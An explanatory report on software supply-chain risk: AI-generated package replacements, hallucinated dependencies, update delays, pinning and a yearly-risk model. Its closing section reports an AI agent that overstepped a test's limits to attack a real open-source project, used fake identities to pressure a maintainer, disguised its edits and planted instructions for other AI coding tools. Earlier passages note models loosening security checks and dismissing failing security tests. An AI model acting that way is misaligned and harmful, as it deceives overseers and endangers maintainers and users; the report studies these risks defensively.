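The Python library html-sanitizer, for example, removes dangerous parts of web pages. It used to clean the text before converting unusual characters to their ordinary forms. The conversion could turn harmless symbols into HTML tags, so a script could reappear. Its developers fixed this by converting the characters first. On this SusVibes task, Fable 5.1 rewrote the roughly 300-line function and was the only model on Endor Labs' leaderboard to get the order right. The functional tests pass in either order, so a team that replaced the library and ran only those tests could easily ship the old flaw.

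CWEval, the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, consists of 119 standalone functions that average about ten lines, which is closer to the size of a small utility. Even at this size, every family of models produced working code more often than secure code. Most models, for example, wrote logging functions that let an attacker forge entries by putting line breaks in the text.

Wu and colleagues' results don't support the idea that a replacement is safer just because it is small. Their agents wrote secure code at least as often when they rebuilt a large part of a program as when they filled in a function. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling in a function tends to follow the surrounding code, which was designed around the vulnerable version.

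The kind of code seems to matter more than its length.

| Type of flaw | Working and secure, all six agents |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| File paths | 24.3% |
| Injected commands or code | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of saved objects | 19.0% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Missing checks on input | 14.6% |
| Requests to forbidden addresses | 2.4% |
| Exposed information | 0.7% |

Agents did best on memory errors, which are fixed by a local check that careful programmers include anyway. Ordinary Python code rarely has such errors, so this strength matters very little for a replacement that uses only the standard library. The agents almost never succeeded when the program needed a policy that the description did not mention, such as which addresses a server may contact. An in-house web client may need that kind of policy. A module that retries failed operations needs far fewer security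 decisions and would probably do much better than any of these figures suggest.

Writing less code can also remove a danger. A YAML reader that returns only text, numbers, lists and mappings cannot create other objects, so it could not have had the flaw in Kimi K3's import service. But a rule that allows only the standard library sometimes forces the model to write the difficult part itself. Python's standard library can escape every tag in a text so that a browser displays it as plain characters, but it has no function that removes dangerous tags and keeps harmless ones, so anyone who replaces html-sanitizer has to write one.

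### Asking for secure code

Wu and colleagues repeated their test with one extra sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and it produced almost as much working code as before. Two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one. This is a large benefit for a single sentence, though most tasks still ended in insecure or broken code. The agents continued to fail nearly every task about exposed information or forbidden addresses.

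General security advice can also make an agent write code that doesn't work. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks. It reports that a request for security raised the share of secure code from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of working code from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that was both secure and working rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%. These scores are far above those of Wu and colleagues, which shows how much the choice of tasks affects results.

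More specific instructions seem to work better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave a model the 28 BaxBench descriptions with one Python framework, FastAPI.

| What the prompt contained | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 26 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Security requirements from a general collection | 21 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
| Instructions written to match the attacks | 27 of 28 | 23 of 28 |

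The general requirements raised the share of working programs that were secure from 65% to 86%, but mostly because fewer programs worked. The instructions that matched the attacks increased the number of secure programs by six. Vero and colleagues call such instructions unrealistic, because a developer can't normally know which flaws an attacker will try to exploit.

Someone replacing a package knows some of the weaknesses to avoid from the original's security advisories, and can give these to the model. The advice should describe each weakness in detail. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent only the general type of weakness to avoid, its secure score rose from 11.8% to only 15.1%, though the agent used a 2025 model.

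### Packages that do not exist

When a model writes code that uses outside packages, it sometimes invents a plausible package name. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. But an attacker who notices the name can register it and publish malware under it. The next developer who installs the package the model named then gets the malware. This resembles typosquatting, except that the wrong name comes from the model instead of a developer's typo.

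Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, and compared the package names with lists of real packages. On average, 19.6% of the packages named did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 21% for open ones, and the models invented 205,474 different names.

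To exploit invented package names, an attacker needs ones that models produce repeatedly. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated the same requests ten times, about 60% of the invented names appeared more than once, including about 45% that appeared every time. An attacker could therefore ask a popular model ordinary programming questions, collect the invented names that recur, and register them.

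The percentages are shares of package names, not of programs. They are probably higher than a developer would see, because the researchers looked for installation commands in the answers and also asked the models which packages the code needed and which others might help. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, found that models invent more names when asked for recommendations.

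The models tested are also old, since the study began in February 2024. Current models probably invent fewer names, and an agent that runs its own code will usually notice when an installation fails. But once an attacker has registered an invented name, the installation succeeds and the name appears in the registry, so neither running the code nor checking the registry protects the developer.

### Old versions of real packages

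Models also name vulnerable versions of real packages. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and asked for the version of each package the code used. Among the tasks where a model named versions, 36.7% to 55.7% included at least one version with a known vulnerability.

In most cases, the vulnerability had become public before the model's training data ended. The models tended to choose the same popular releases, which came out 9 to 31 months before their training data ended, probably because the web contains many more examples of an old, popular version than of a recent fix. One model specified version 41.0.3 of Python's cryptography package, which has seven known vulnerabilities and installs without any warning.

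Wang and colleagues chose questions so that each package had a similar chance of appearing, so the figures don't describe a typical project. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version limits from an outside source helped a good deal.

Models sometimes invent package versions too. Wang and colleagues cite an industry analysis of 36,870 package upgrade recommendations, in which 27.8% of the suggested versions did not exist. This is the most recent such figure, but it covers versions rather than package names, so it can't be compared with Spracklen and colleagues' rates.

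A model that has no instructions about packages will often use them, so a developer who wants code without dependencies has to ask for it. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, asked six models 112 Python questions. The answers imported 87 different libraries, of which 54.0% were third-party and 41.4% came from the standard library. These percentages count each library once, however often the models used it, so they don't show which kind the models use more often.

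The remaining 4.6% were names that matched neither kind. Most belonged to real packages that are imported under one name and installed under another. The models also used myapp as a placeholder for the developer's own program. A package called myapp exists on PyPI, so a developer or agent that tried to install every missing import would download a stranger's code.

### What a stdlib-only rule removes

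A stdlib-only rule prevents all these mistakes in the code it covers. Python includes a list of its standard modules, so a short script can find every import in a file and reject any name that isn't on the list, whether it is real, misspelled or invented. The rule also leaves the model no package versions to choose.

A model can still misuse the standard library by calling a function that doesn't exist or importing a module that newer versions of Python have removed, such as cgi. These errors usually stop the program, and they become dangerous only if someone tries to fix them by installing a package with a similar name, which the rule forbids.

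The rule does not prevent faulty logic, and Python's standard library offers many ways to write insecure code without importing a third-party package. Its pickle module saves Python objects to a file, and loading a malicious file can run an attacker's code. Its random module is fine for simulations but unsafe for generating passwords, like the JavaScript function that would have made nanoid's IDs predictable. In BaxBench's calculator task, the shortest solution passes the user's text to a built-in function that runs it as Python code.

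Removing a framework can also remove its safe defaults. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had two agents build the same web application and ran 33 attacks against the finished versions. They attribute most of the differences in the scores to the framework. That is a good reason to keep a web framework even if a model could write a small server to replace it.

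The rule also needs to cover more than the program's imports. Li and Gao gave four models 439,138 prompts and found that the models invent web domains and GitHub accounts as well as packages. The models did especially badly with components for build pipelines, where most of their recommendations did not exist. An attacker could register a missing account and publish a malicious component there, with effects much like those of the altered Trivy component in March. A team is still exposed to this attack if it allows only standard modules in its Python files but lets a model write its pipeline settings without checking them.

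### Can reviewers find the flaws?

A reviewer may catch what the tests miss, but people often trust generated code too much. Kadam cites a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Automatic scanners can miss many flaws in model-written code. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe an earlier test of code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which the scanner CodeQL found the expected weakness in about 18% of the samples, while human reviewers found it in about 74%. A scanner checks for patterns covered by its rules, so it can easily miss an unusual version of the same mistake.

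Haynes roughly estimates the cost of careful review. In Endor Labs' tests, Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches for $672. Only 67 were secure, but someone would have to read all 156 to find out which. At half an hour per patch and $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800. This would raise the cost of each secure patch from about $10 to about $126, assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes.

The price would be lower for one small module, but a reviewer who doesn't know about html-sanitizer's old flaw might see nothing wrong with cleaning the text first.

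Using a second model as the reviewer is cheaper. Different models make different mistakes, so one may detect a flaw another left in. In Wu and colleagues' tests, at least one of the six agents wrote secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone. The 44% is an upper limit for this group, because someone would still have to recognise which of the six versions was secure.

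Models have trouble recognizing security weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues had an agent choose the likely types of weakness from a list before it wrote any code. It chose about seven per task and still missed the relevant type at least a third of the time. Kimi K3's own tests sometimes revealed a security problem, but the model then treated the test as too strict.

Kadam compared a reviewer agent with a simpler approach: generating several versions and using a scanner to help pick the best. For the same number of model calls, the simpler approach did as well or better in most comparisons. A team should therefore not assume that code is safe because a second agent approved it. Asking another company's model to look for specific flaws previously found in the original package may work better, but none of these studies tested that.

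### Audits of popular packages

Widely used software is now also reviewed by AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that it had not released to the public, so that they could secure their software. Ong and Vikati credit this programme, Project Glasswing, with finding previously unknown flaws in decades-old code.

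It is less clear how much this improved on earlier methods. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an uncertain practical gain in finding them. Even a moderate improvement is valuable when millions of programs use the same code, because old flaws in popular libraries had survived years of human attention.

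Such a programme won't cover a company's private web client, but the company can run its own audit and no longer needs special access to do it. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and anyone can use GPT-5.5. For a module of a few hundred lines, the model itself should cost little.

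The work around the audit is the larger burden. Someone has to set it up, sort real flaws from false alarms, fix the flaws, and repeat the process when the code changes. Commercial models also have safeguards against misuse that can interfere with legitimate security work. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's safety filter rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts at ordinary programming tasks.

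When an audit finds a flaw in a popular package, all its users can install the same fix. The owner of a private rewrite has to pay for any audits and fixes. A team that replaces twenty packages with in-house code should therefore budget for auditing twenty modules, or replace only packages so simple that there is little to audit.

### Code recalled from memory

A model that writes a replacement may be repeating code from its training data. Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 120 failed attempts, 20 for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including the vulnerability, and occasionally loosened a strict check. Claude Fable 5 reproduced the most code word for word. The agents had no internet access, and the researchers had removed every copy of the missing code, so the reproduced code must have come from the models' training data.

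Endor Labs found similar signs in its own tests. Some generated code contained long comments identical to those in the original project, and reference numbers of vulnerabilities that did not appear in the task.

So even after the developer removes the old package's name from the project, the new file may contain part of an old release, perhaps from before a security fix. A scanner that compares names and versions won't detect that code. Searching the web for a few distinctive lines of the new file is an easy way to check, though it will miss code that the model has changed.

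Someone could also tamper with a model's training data so that the model writes unsafe code in certain situations. Li and Gao mention this risk but leave it out of their study.

### The dispute over chardet 7.0

Recalled code also raises a legal question. The Python package chardet guesses which character encoding a text uses, so that a program can display it correctly. Mark Pilgrim wrote the original version, and Dan Blanchard has maintained the package for more than a decade. Its licence, the LGPL, required anyone who distributed a modified version to keep the same licence.

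In March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0, which he had rewritten from scratch with Claude. It kept the package's name and functions but had the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the licence notice stays with the code. Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He argued that they knew the original code well, so the new version was not a clean-room rewrite, which is written by people who have never seen the old code.

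Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code, but said the new code was independent. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to use code under the old licence. When he compared the two versions with a tool that detects copied code, it found less than 2% similarity.

The comparison is good evidence against large-scale copying, but it doesn't settle the legal question, which also depends on what the new version took from the old one's design. Chardet's source was very probably in Claude's training data, so even a developer who had never read it could not have guaranteed a traditional clean-room rewrite. The same doubt applies to Lexo, because hiding the source code from a model doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

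The licensing risk is usually smaller for a company that keeps the replacement private than for one that ships it to customers, because conditions like the LGPL's mostly apply when someone distributes the code. If an agent reads the original source, as in the Purdue experiment, the safest course is to treat the result as a modified copy and follow the original licence. For nanoid, which has an MIT licence, that means little more than keeping a copyright notice in the file.

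The dispute also shows that model-written code can enter a project through an existing dependency. chardet's users had not asked for a rewrite, and many probably didn't know about it. Anyone who had not pinned an earlier version got the new code the next time they installed the package.

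## What removal changes, compared with other defences

Removing a package is one of several ways to keep out its malicious releases. The table compares a small in-house replacement with three other defences in the main incidents described so far. In this comparison, pinning means that users had fixed every package by its hash before the attack, and sandboxing means that code could reach only the files and addresses it needed.

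| Incident | Route of entry | Small replacement feasible? | Would it have protected the user? | Pinning | Seven-day delay | Sandboxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | New maintainer added a dependency | Yes | Yes, if it covered flatmap-stream | Yes | No | Partly |
| torchtriton, 2022 | Unclaimed name on PyPI | No | – | Yes, but hashes changed daily | Yes | Mostly |
| xz-utils, 2024 | Malicious co-maintainer | No | – | Yes | No | Unlikely |
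| Ultralytics, 2024 | Tampered build cache, then an old token | Only for running finished models | On those machines | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Copy of real code under a plausible name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Stolen access token | No | – | Yes | Not for moved labels | Yes, away from credentials |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Credentials stolen through Trivy | For one provider | Yes, if nothing else installed LiteLLM | Yes | Yes | Partly |
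| axios, March 2026 | Maintainer's hijacked computer | Often | Yes, if nothing else installed axios | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked key | For one provider | Yes, if nothing else installed LiteLLM | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Pinning looks best partly because of that assumption. A pin made before an attack always keeps the attack out, but the protection lasts only until the developer updates. A developer who updated LiteLLM at noon on March 24 would have pinned the malicious version.

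Replacing packages and delaying updates fail in different cases. A seven-day delay would not have stopped the event-stream attack, because the malicious code went unnoticed for weeks. It probably would not have stopped the postmark-mcp attack either, because it would have ended the day before Koi published its findings. Both packages were small enough to replace, which makes them a better argument for rewriting than LiteLLM, where a one-day delay would have given the same protection for much less work.

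### How quickly people catch malicious releases

Trail of Bits engineer William Woodruff published the best-known argument for delaying the adoption of new releases in November 2025. He looked at how long the malicious release had been available in each of ten well-known attacks. A critical reply, *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), quotes his result that it was available for less than a week in eight of the ten, and that a 14-day delay would have stopped all but one of the attacks.

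Woodruff called the sample very small. Even if he had drawn the ten attacks at random, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 44% to 97%. The sample also leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered.

The axios attack came after Woodruff's analysis but fits the pattern, since people discovered the malicious versions within about three hours. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* calculates that a 12-hour delay would have blocked both this attack and the earlier Nx attack, which was in Woodruff's sample.

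Registries now act quickly once malware is reported. PyPI handled 66% of its 2025 malware reports within four hours and 92% within 24 (PyPI, 2025). These times start when a report arrives, so they exclude the time it takes someone to notice the malware. In the March attack on LiteLLM, PyPI received its first report only about halfway through the two and a half hours before the quarantine. In the Nx attack, according to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*, more than four hours passed before anyone alerted npm, which then removed the packages within an hour.

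An older study by Ohm and colleagues (2020), cited in *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025), found a much longer delay, with malicious packages taking an average of 209 days to be reported and taken down. Registries have become faster since then, but the figures probably also differ because the samples contain different packages. Thousands of people install LiteLLM every minute, so somebody soon notices a fault in it. Malware in a package with forty users can go unnoticed for months, and a seven-day wait gives little protection against it.

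### What waiting does not stop

Attackers can adapt to a delay. ActiveState's *beyond dependency cooldowns* quotes Datadog's warning that patient attackers may make their malware wait before it runs. That would defeat a delay if people discover malware only through its effects, though a scanner that reads the code could still find it. insanitybit suggests that an attacker who controls a package could also announce a vulnerability in an older version, so that users rush to install the malicious one as a fix. This is a realistic concern because Dependabot exempts security fixes from its delay.

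The exemption exists because delaying the installation of a real fix is also dangerous. Willison (2025) calls this the one counter-argument to delays and recommends following security advisories closely. A team that does so can install an urgent fix early, after checking that the advisory is genuine.

Another objection to delays, which Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, is that people who wait rely on those who don't to get hacked first and raise the alarm. The March attack on LiteLLM gives this some support, because a victim discovered the malware by accident and PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users. In the October attack, however, a researcher at a security company reported the malicious release within half an hour. Security companies can examine new releases without becoming victims, so a delay would still be useful if everyone adopted it. Paterson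 would prefer registries to hold every new upload in a queue before releasing it, which would protect people who never change their settings.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that only 135 (9%) had set a delay on updates by the end of April 2026, most often seven days. None of the 135 had completely removed the delay. Another repository had misspelled the setting, so its intended four-day delay had no effect. The study ended before Dependabot introduced a three-day default delay in July, and it did not measure whether the delays had stopped any attacks.

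Dependabot's delay covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer who types an install command needs a delay in the installer too. According to Willison, npm added one in February 2026, while pip accepted a fixed cut-off date from January and a rolling period from April.

Coding agents make this more important because they install packages themselves. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom Security estimates agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells protection against malicious packages, and its customers may not be typical. A delay in a project's npm settings applies to agents as well as people, because npm reads the same settings whoever runs it. But ActiveState, another vendor, is partly right that the delay doesn't bind an agent,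 which can use a different installer or work in a new container that lacks the settings file.

insanitybit would rather see package managers run installations in a sandbox, with no access to credentials and little access to the network. This would weaken many attacks however long the malware had gone unnoticed. It would not be enough alone, because in several of the attacks insanitybit discusses, including the one on chalk, the malicious code ran when the finished program did.

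### A simple model of the risk

Let pᵢ be the probability that package i ships a malicious release during a year, and qᵢ the probability that the project installs that release before someone removes it. If the packages are independent, the project's yearly risk is

R = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢqᵢ).

Each bracket is the probability that one package does no harm that year. Multiplying the brackets gives the probability that no package does.

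Suppose a project has 71 packages, with these invented probabilities:

| Packages | Number | p | q | p × q for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure utilities | 50 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.04% |
| A much-attacked gateway | 1 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Packages too large to replace | 20 | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |

A seven-day delay changes q but not p. If it stops 80% of malicious releases, as in Woodruff's sample, q falls from 20% to 4%. The comparison assumes for now that the replacements have no flaws.

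| What the team does | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6% |
| Removes the 50 utilities | 7.8% |
| Removes the gateway | 5.8% |
| Removes all 51 | 3.9% |
| Keeps everything and waits seven days | 2.0% |
| Removes the gateway and waits seven days | 1.2% |

With these invented numbers, removing the gateway helps about twice as much as removing all 50 utilities, but a team with different packages could get the opposite result.

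The advantage of waiting depends less on those numbers. When the individual risks are small, the total risk is close to their sum, so a delay that cuts every q by 80% removes about 80% of the total. Removing packages does better only if those packages carry more than 80% of the risk, and few projects can rewrite that much of what they use.

The delay may work better for some packages than for others. If it did not reduce the risk from the 50 obscure utilities at all, the total risk with every package kept would be 3.5% instead of 2.0%, still slightly below the 3.9% from removing all 51 packages.

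### When one theft opens many packages

The formula assumes that attacks on different packages are independent. In practice, one person often publishes many packages, and a single stolen password can give an attacker control of all of them.

Suppose one account publishes all 50 utilities, with a 2% chance each year that an attacker steals its password and poisons every package. If that happens, the project has a 20% chance of installing the poisoned packages, and it would get all of them at once because it installs its packages together. The yearly risk from the utilities is then 2% × 20% = 0.4%. Someone who entered p = 2% for each package and treated the packages as independent would get 18%.

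The error also distorts the estimated value of removal. In this example, removing 49 of the 50 packages doesn't lower the risk, because the attacker can still get in through the last one, but the formula shows a small reduction for each package removed. A team should therefore group its packages by publisher and try to remove whole groups.

Attacks on different publishers are not independent, because one can lead to another, as the theft from Trivy led to the theft from LiteLLM. Worms, which are malware that spreads itself, automate this process. According to a count by the security company ReversingLabs, reported in Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026), the Shai-Hulud worm compromised more than 1,000 npm packages in two waves. Removal protects a team only against the packages it has dropped, while a delay in the installer covers every package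 in such a wave, including those the team has never heard of.

### Adding flaws in the replacements

Now let fᵢ be the probability that, within a year, someone exploits a flaw in the code that replaces package i. Removing the package takes the bracket (1 − pᵢqᵢ) out of the formula and puts (1 − fᵢ) in its place. If a malicious release and an exploited flaw do equal harm, the replacement lowers the risk only when

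fᵢ < pᵢqᵢ.

In the invented project, the highest acceptable yearly chance of an exploited flaw would be:

| Replacement for | Without a delay | With a seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| One obscure utility | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 12,500 |
| The gateway | 1 in 25 | 1 in 125 |

If each of the 50 small replacements carried a 1 in 1,000 risk, removing the utilities would raise the project's risk from 9.6% to 12.3%. Replacing the gateway with code that carried a 1 in 100 risk would lower it to 6.8%. With a seven-day delay in place, the same gateway replacement would raise the risk slightly, because the delay would already have removed most of the risk the replacement was meant to avoid.

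Nobody has measured f for real replacements. It should be well below the share of insecure code in Wu and colleagues' tests, since an attacker has to find the flaw and be able to reach it. It also varies greatly with what the code does. A function that pads text with spaces has almost no room for an exploitable flaw, so replacing the package can reduce overall risk even if it was very unlikely to turn malicious. An HTML sanitizer has plenty of room for such flaws because it handles untrusted text.

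The original package may have exploitable flaws. If vᵢ is the yearly chance that someone exploits one of them in this project, the condition becomes fᵢ < pᵢqᵢ + vᵢ. This favours replacements that leave out risky features, such as a YAML reader that cannot create arbitrary objects.

Equal harm is also a strong assumption. A malicious release often takes every credential on the machine, while a flaw in a logging function may only let someone forge a log entry. If the malicious release did ten times as much damage as the flaw, the limit for a small utility without a delay would rise from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 250. But a flaw in password-checking code could be as damaging as any malicious package.

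### Pinning only part of the tree

Many developers pin the packages they list themselves but not the transitive ones. He, Vasilescu and Kästner tested how much this helps by simulating a year of updates for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects, first with each project's usual settings and then with every direct dependency pinned.

Pinning barely reduced the number of places where a new release could enter automatically, from a median of 65 to 60. The typical project outside the registry had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, so its developers controlled only a small part of the dependency tree.

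In dependency trees of about 500 packages or more, pinning slightly increased exposure. When two packages accept a range of versions of a third, npm can usually install one copy of the third that suits both. If the project pins an old version of one of the two, npm may have to install a second copy of the third, which can bring in further packages. This is peculiar to npm, since with pip such a conflict tends to stop the installation.

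Pinning without later updates also left more known vulnerabilities in place, an average of 2.7 per project instead of 2.1.

The study counts every package as an equally likely target. If attackers concentrate on a few popular packages, pinning one of those directly gives more protection than the count suggests. The title, *Pinning Is Futile*, refers only to pinning direct dependencies. For applications, He, Vasilescu and Kästner recommend a lock file, which fixes the version of every package in the dependency tree. Of the projects outside the registry, 44% had saved one with their code. A team that already keeps a lock file gets most of the protection in the table's pinning column, as long as its build system installs from the file and someone reviews the changes in each update.

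### Valid signatures on malicious releases

Signed publishing is meant to make it harder to release a package in someone else's name. Trusted Publishing can do this only if the registry correctly identifies the build pipeline.

npm had a flaw in how it did this. Bloom Security found that npm identified the trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number, according to Adebayo. Names on GitHub can change hands when an owner renames or deletes an account, so the danger was presumably that a newcomer could take an old name and inherit its right to publish. The attacker would not have needed to steal any credentials. GitHub released a fix on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

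Bloom counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads in total. That averages roughly 6,700 lifetime downloads per package, which is very few for npm, and some of those came from bots. Most of the packages were probably obscure or abandoned. A project can still install such a package as a transitive dependency, and few people would be watching it.

Signing can also work as intended and still not protect users. In August 2026 an attacker compromised a release of a tool that generates code for web applications. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the release carried valid npm provenance (a signed build record). The malware ran on installation, collected cloud credentials and republished itself on npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry.

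The record was accurate, as it had been in the first Ultralytics attack and the second LiteLLM attack. A user who treats a valid signature as a sign of safety may therefore be worse off than one who ignores it. Removing a package protects the project whether the attacker has stolen the publisher's password or taken over its pipeline, because the project no longer accepts that publisher's releases.

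### Are attacks becoming more common?

PyPI's figures suggest some growth in malware reports. The registry processed more than 2,000 in 2025, and *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) gives a figure of more than 2,800 since the previous year's conference. The two periods overlap by several months, so the recent increase may be larger than the totals imply.

But one attack can produce many reports, as the March compromise of LiteLLM did with 13. PyPI is also growing. It put the number of new projects at 700 to 800 a day in April 2026, and Larson put it at more than 900 soon afterwards. Some of the increase in reports may reflect more uploads and more people checking them.

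Security companies' counts of malicious packages vary too much to settle the question. ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 in 2025, 73% more than in 2024, but its count for PyPI fell by 43%, from 1,575 to 891. Sonatype's total for 2025 was more than 40 times ReversingLabs' overall total. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* reports 394,877 packages in the last three months of the year alone and attributes much of the increase to one automated campaign. An attacker who uploads 100,000 worthless packages greatly raises such a count but adds little risk to a project that installs none of them.

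None of these counts gives the model's p, the probability that a package already in use turns malicious. Larson's talk describes a shift from lookalike names to "packages everybody installs" and lists LiteLLM, telnyx, lightning and xinference, three of which are AI tools. These are too few to give a rate, but together with the attacks on axios, mistralai and Trivy, they make it likely that p has risen for popular packages, especially in AI software.

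### An AI agent that attacked a real project

Attackers may soon have more help from AI, or may be AI agents themselves. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. In its October account, the institute reports that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on people uninvolved in the test (AISI, 2026).

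According to the institute's earlier incident report, the agent prepared a malicious change to a public open-source project and researched its maintainers. It then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

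The fake accounts resemble those in the xz-utils attack, which took more than two years. The agent's attempt failed, but all the unsanctioned activity took place within four days.

The institute had run its test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers don't measure how often an agent would do this in ordinary use, because the institute had given the agents open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits.

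The agent may have believed that its targets were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic has described another incident in which Mythos 5 "went to extensive lengths" to upload a malicious package to PyPI.

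If agents make this kind of pressure easy to apply, the packages most at risk will probably be those with a single overworked maintainer. Many of these are small enough to replace with private in-house code, which strangers cannot propose changes to. But the agent in the institute's test also planted instructions where it expected other AI coding tools to read and follow them. A coding agent that browses the web while writing a replacement could come across similar instructions, so it is safer to give it the specification and tests but no internet access.
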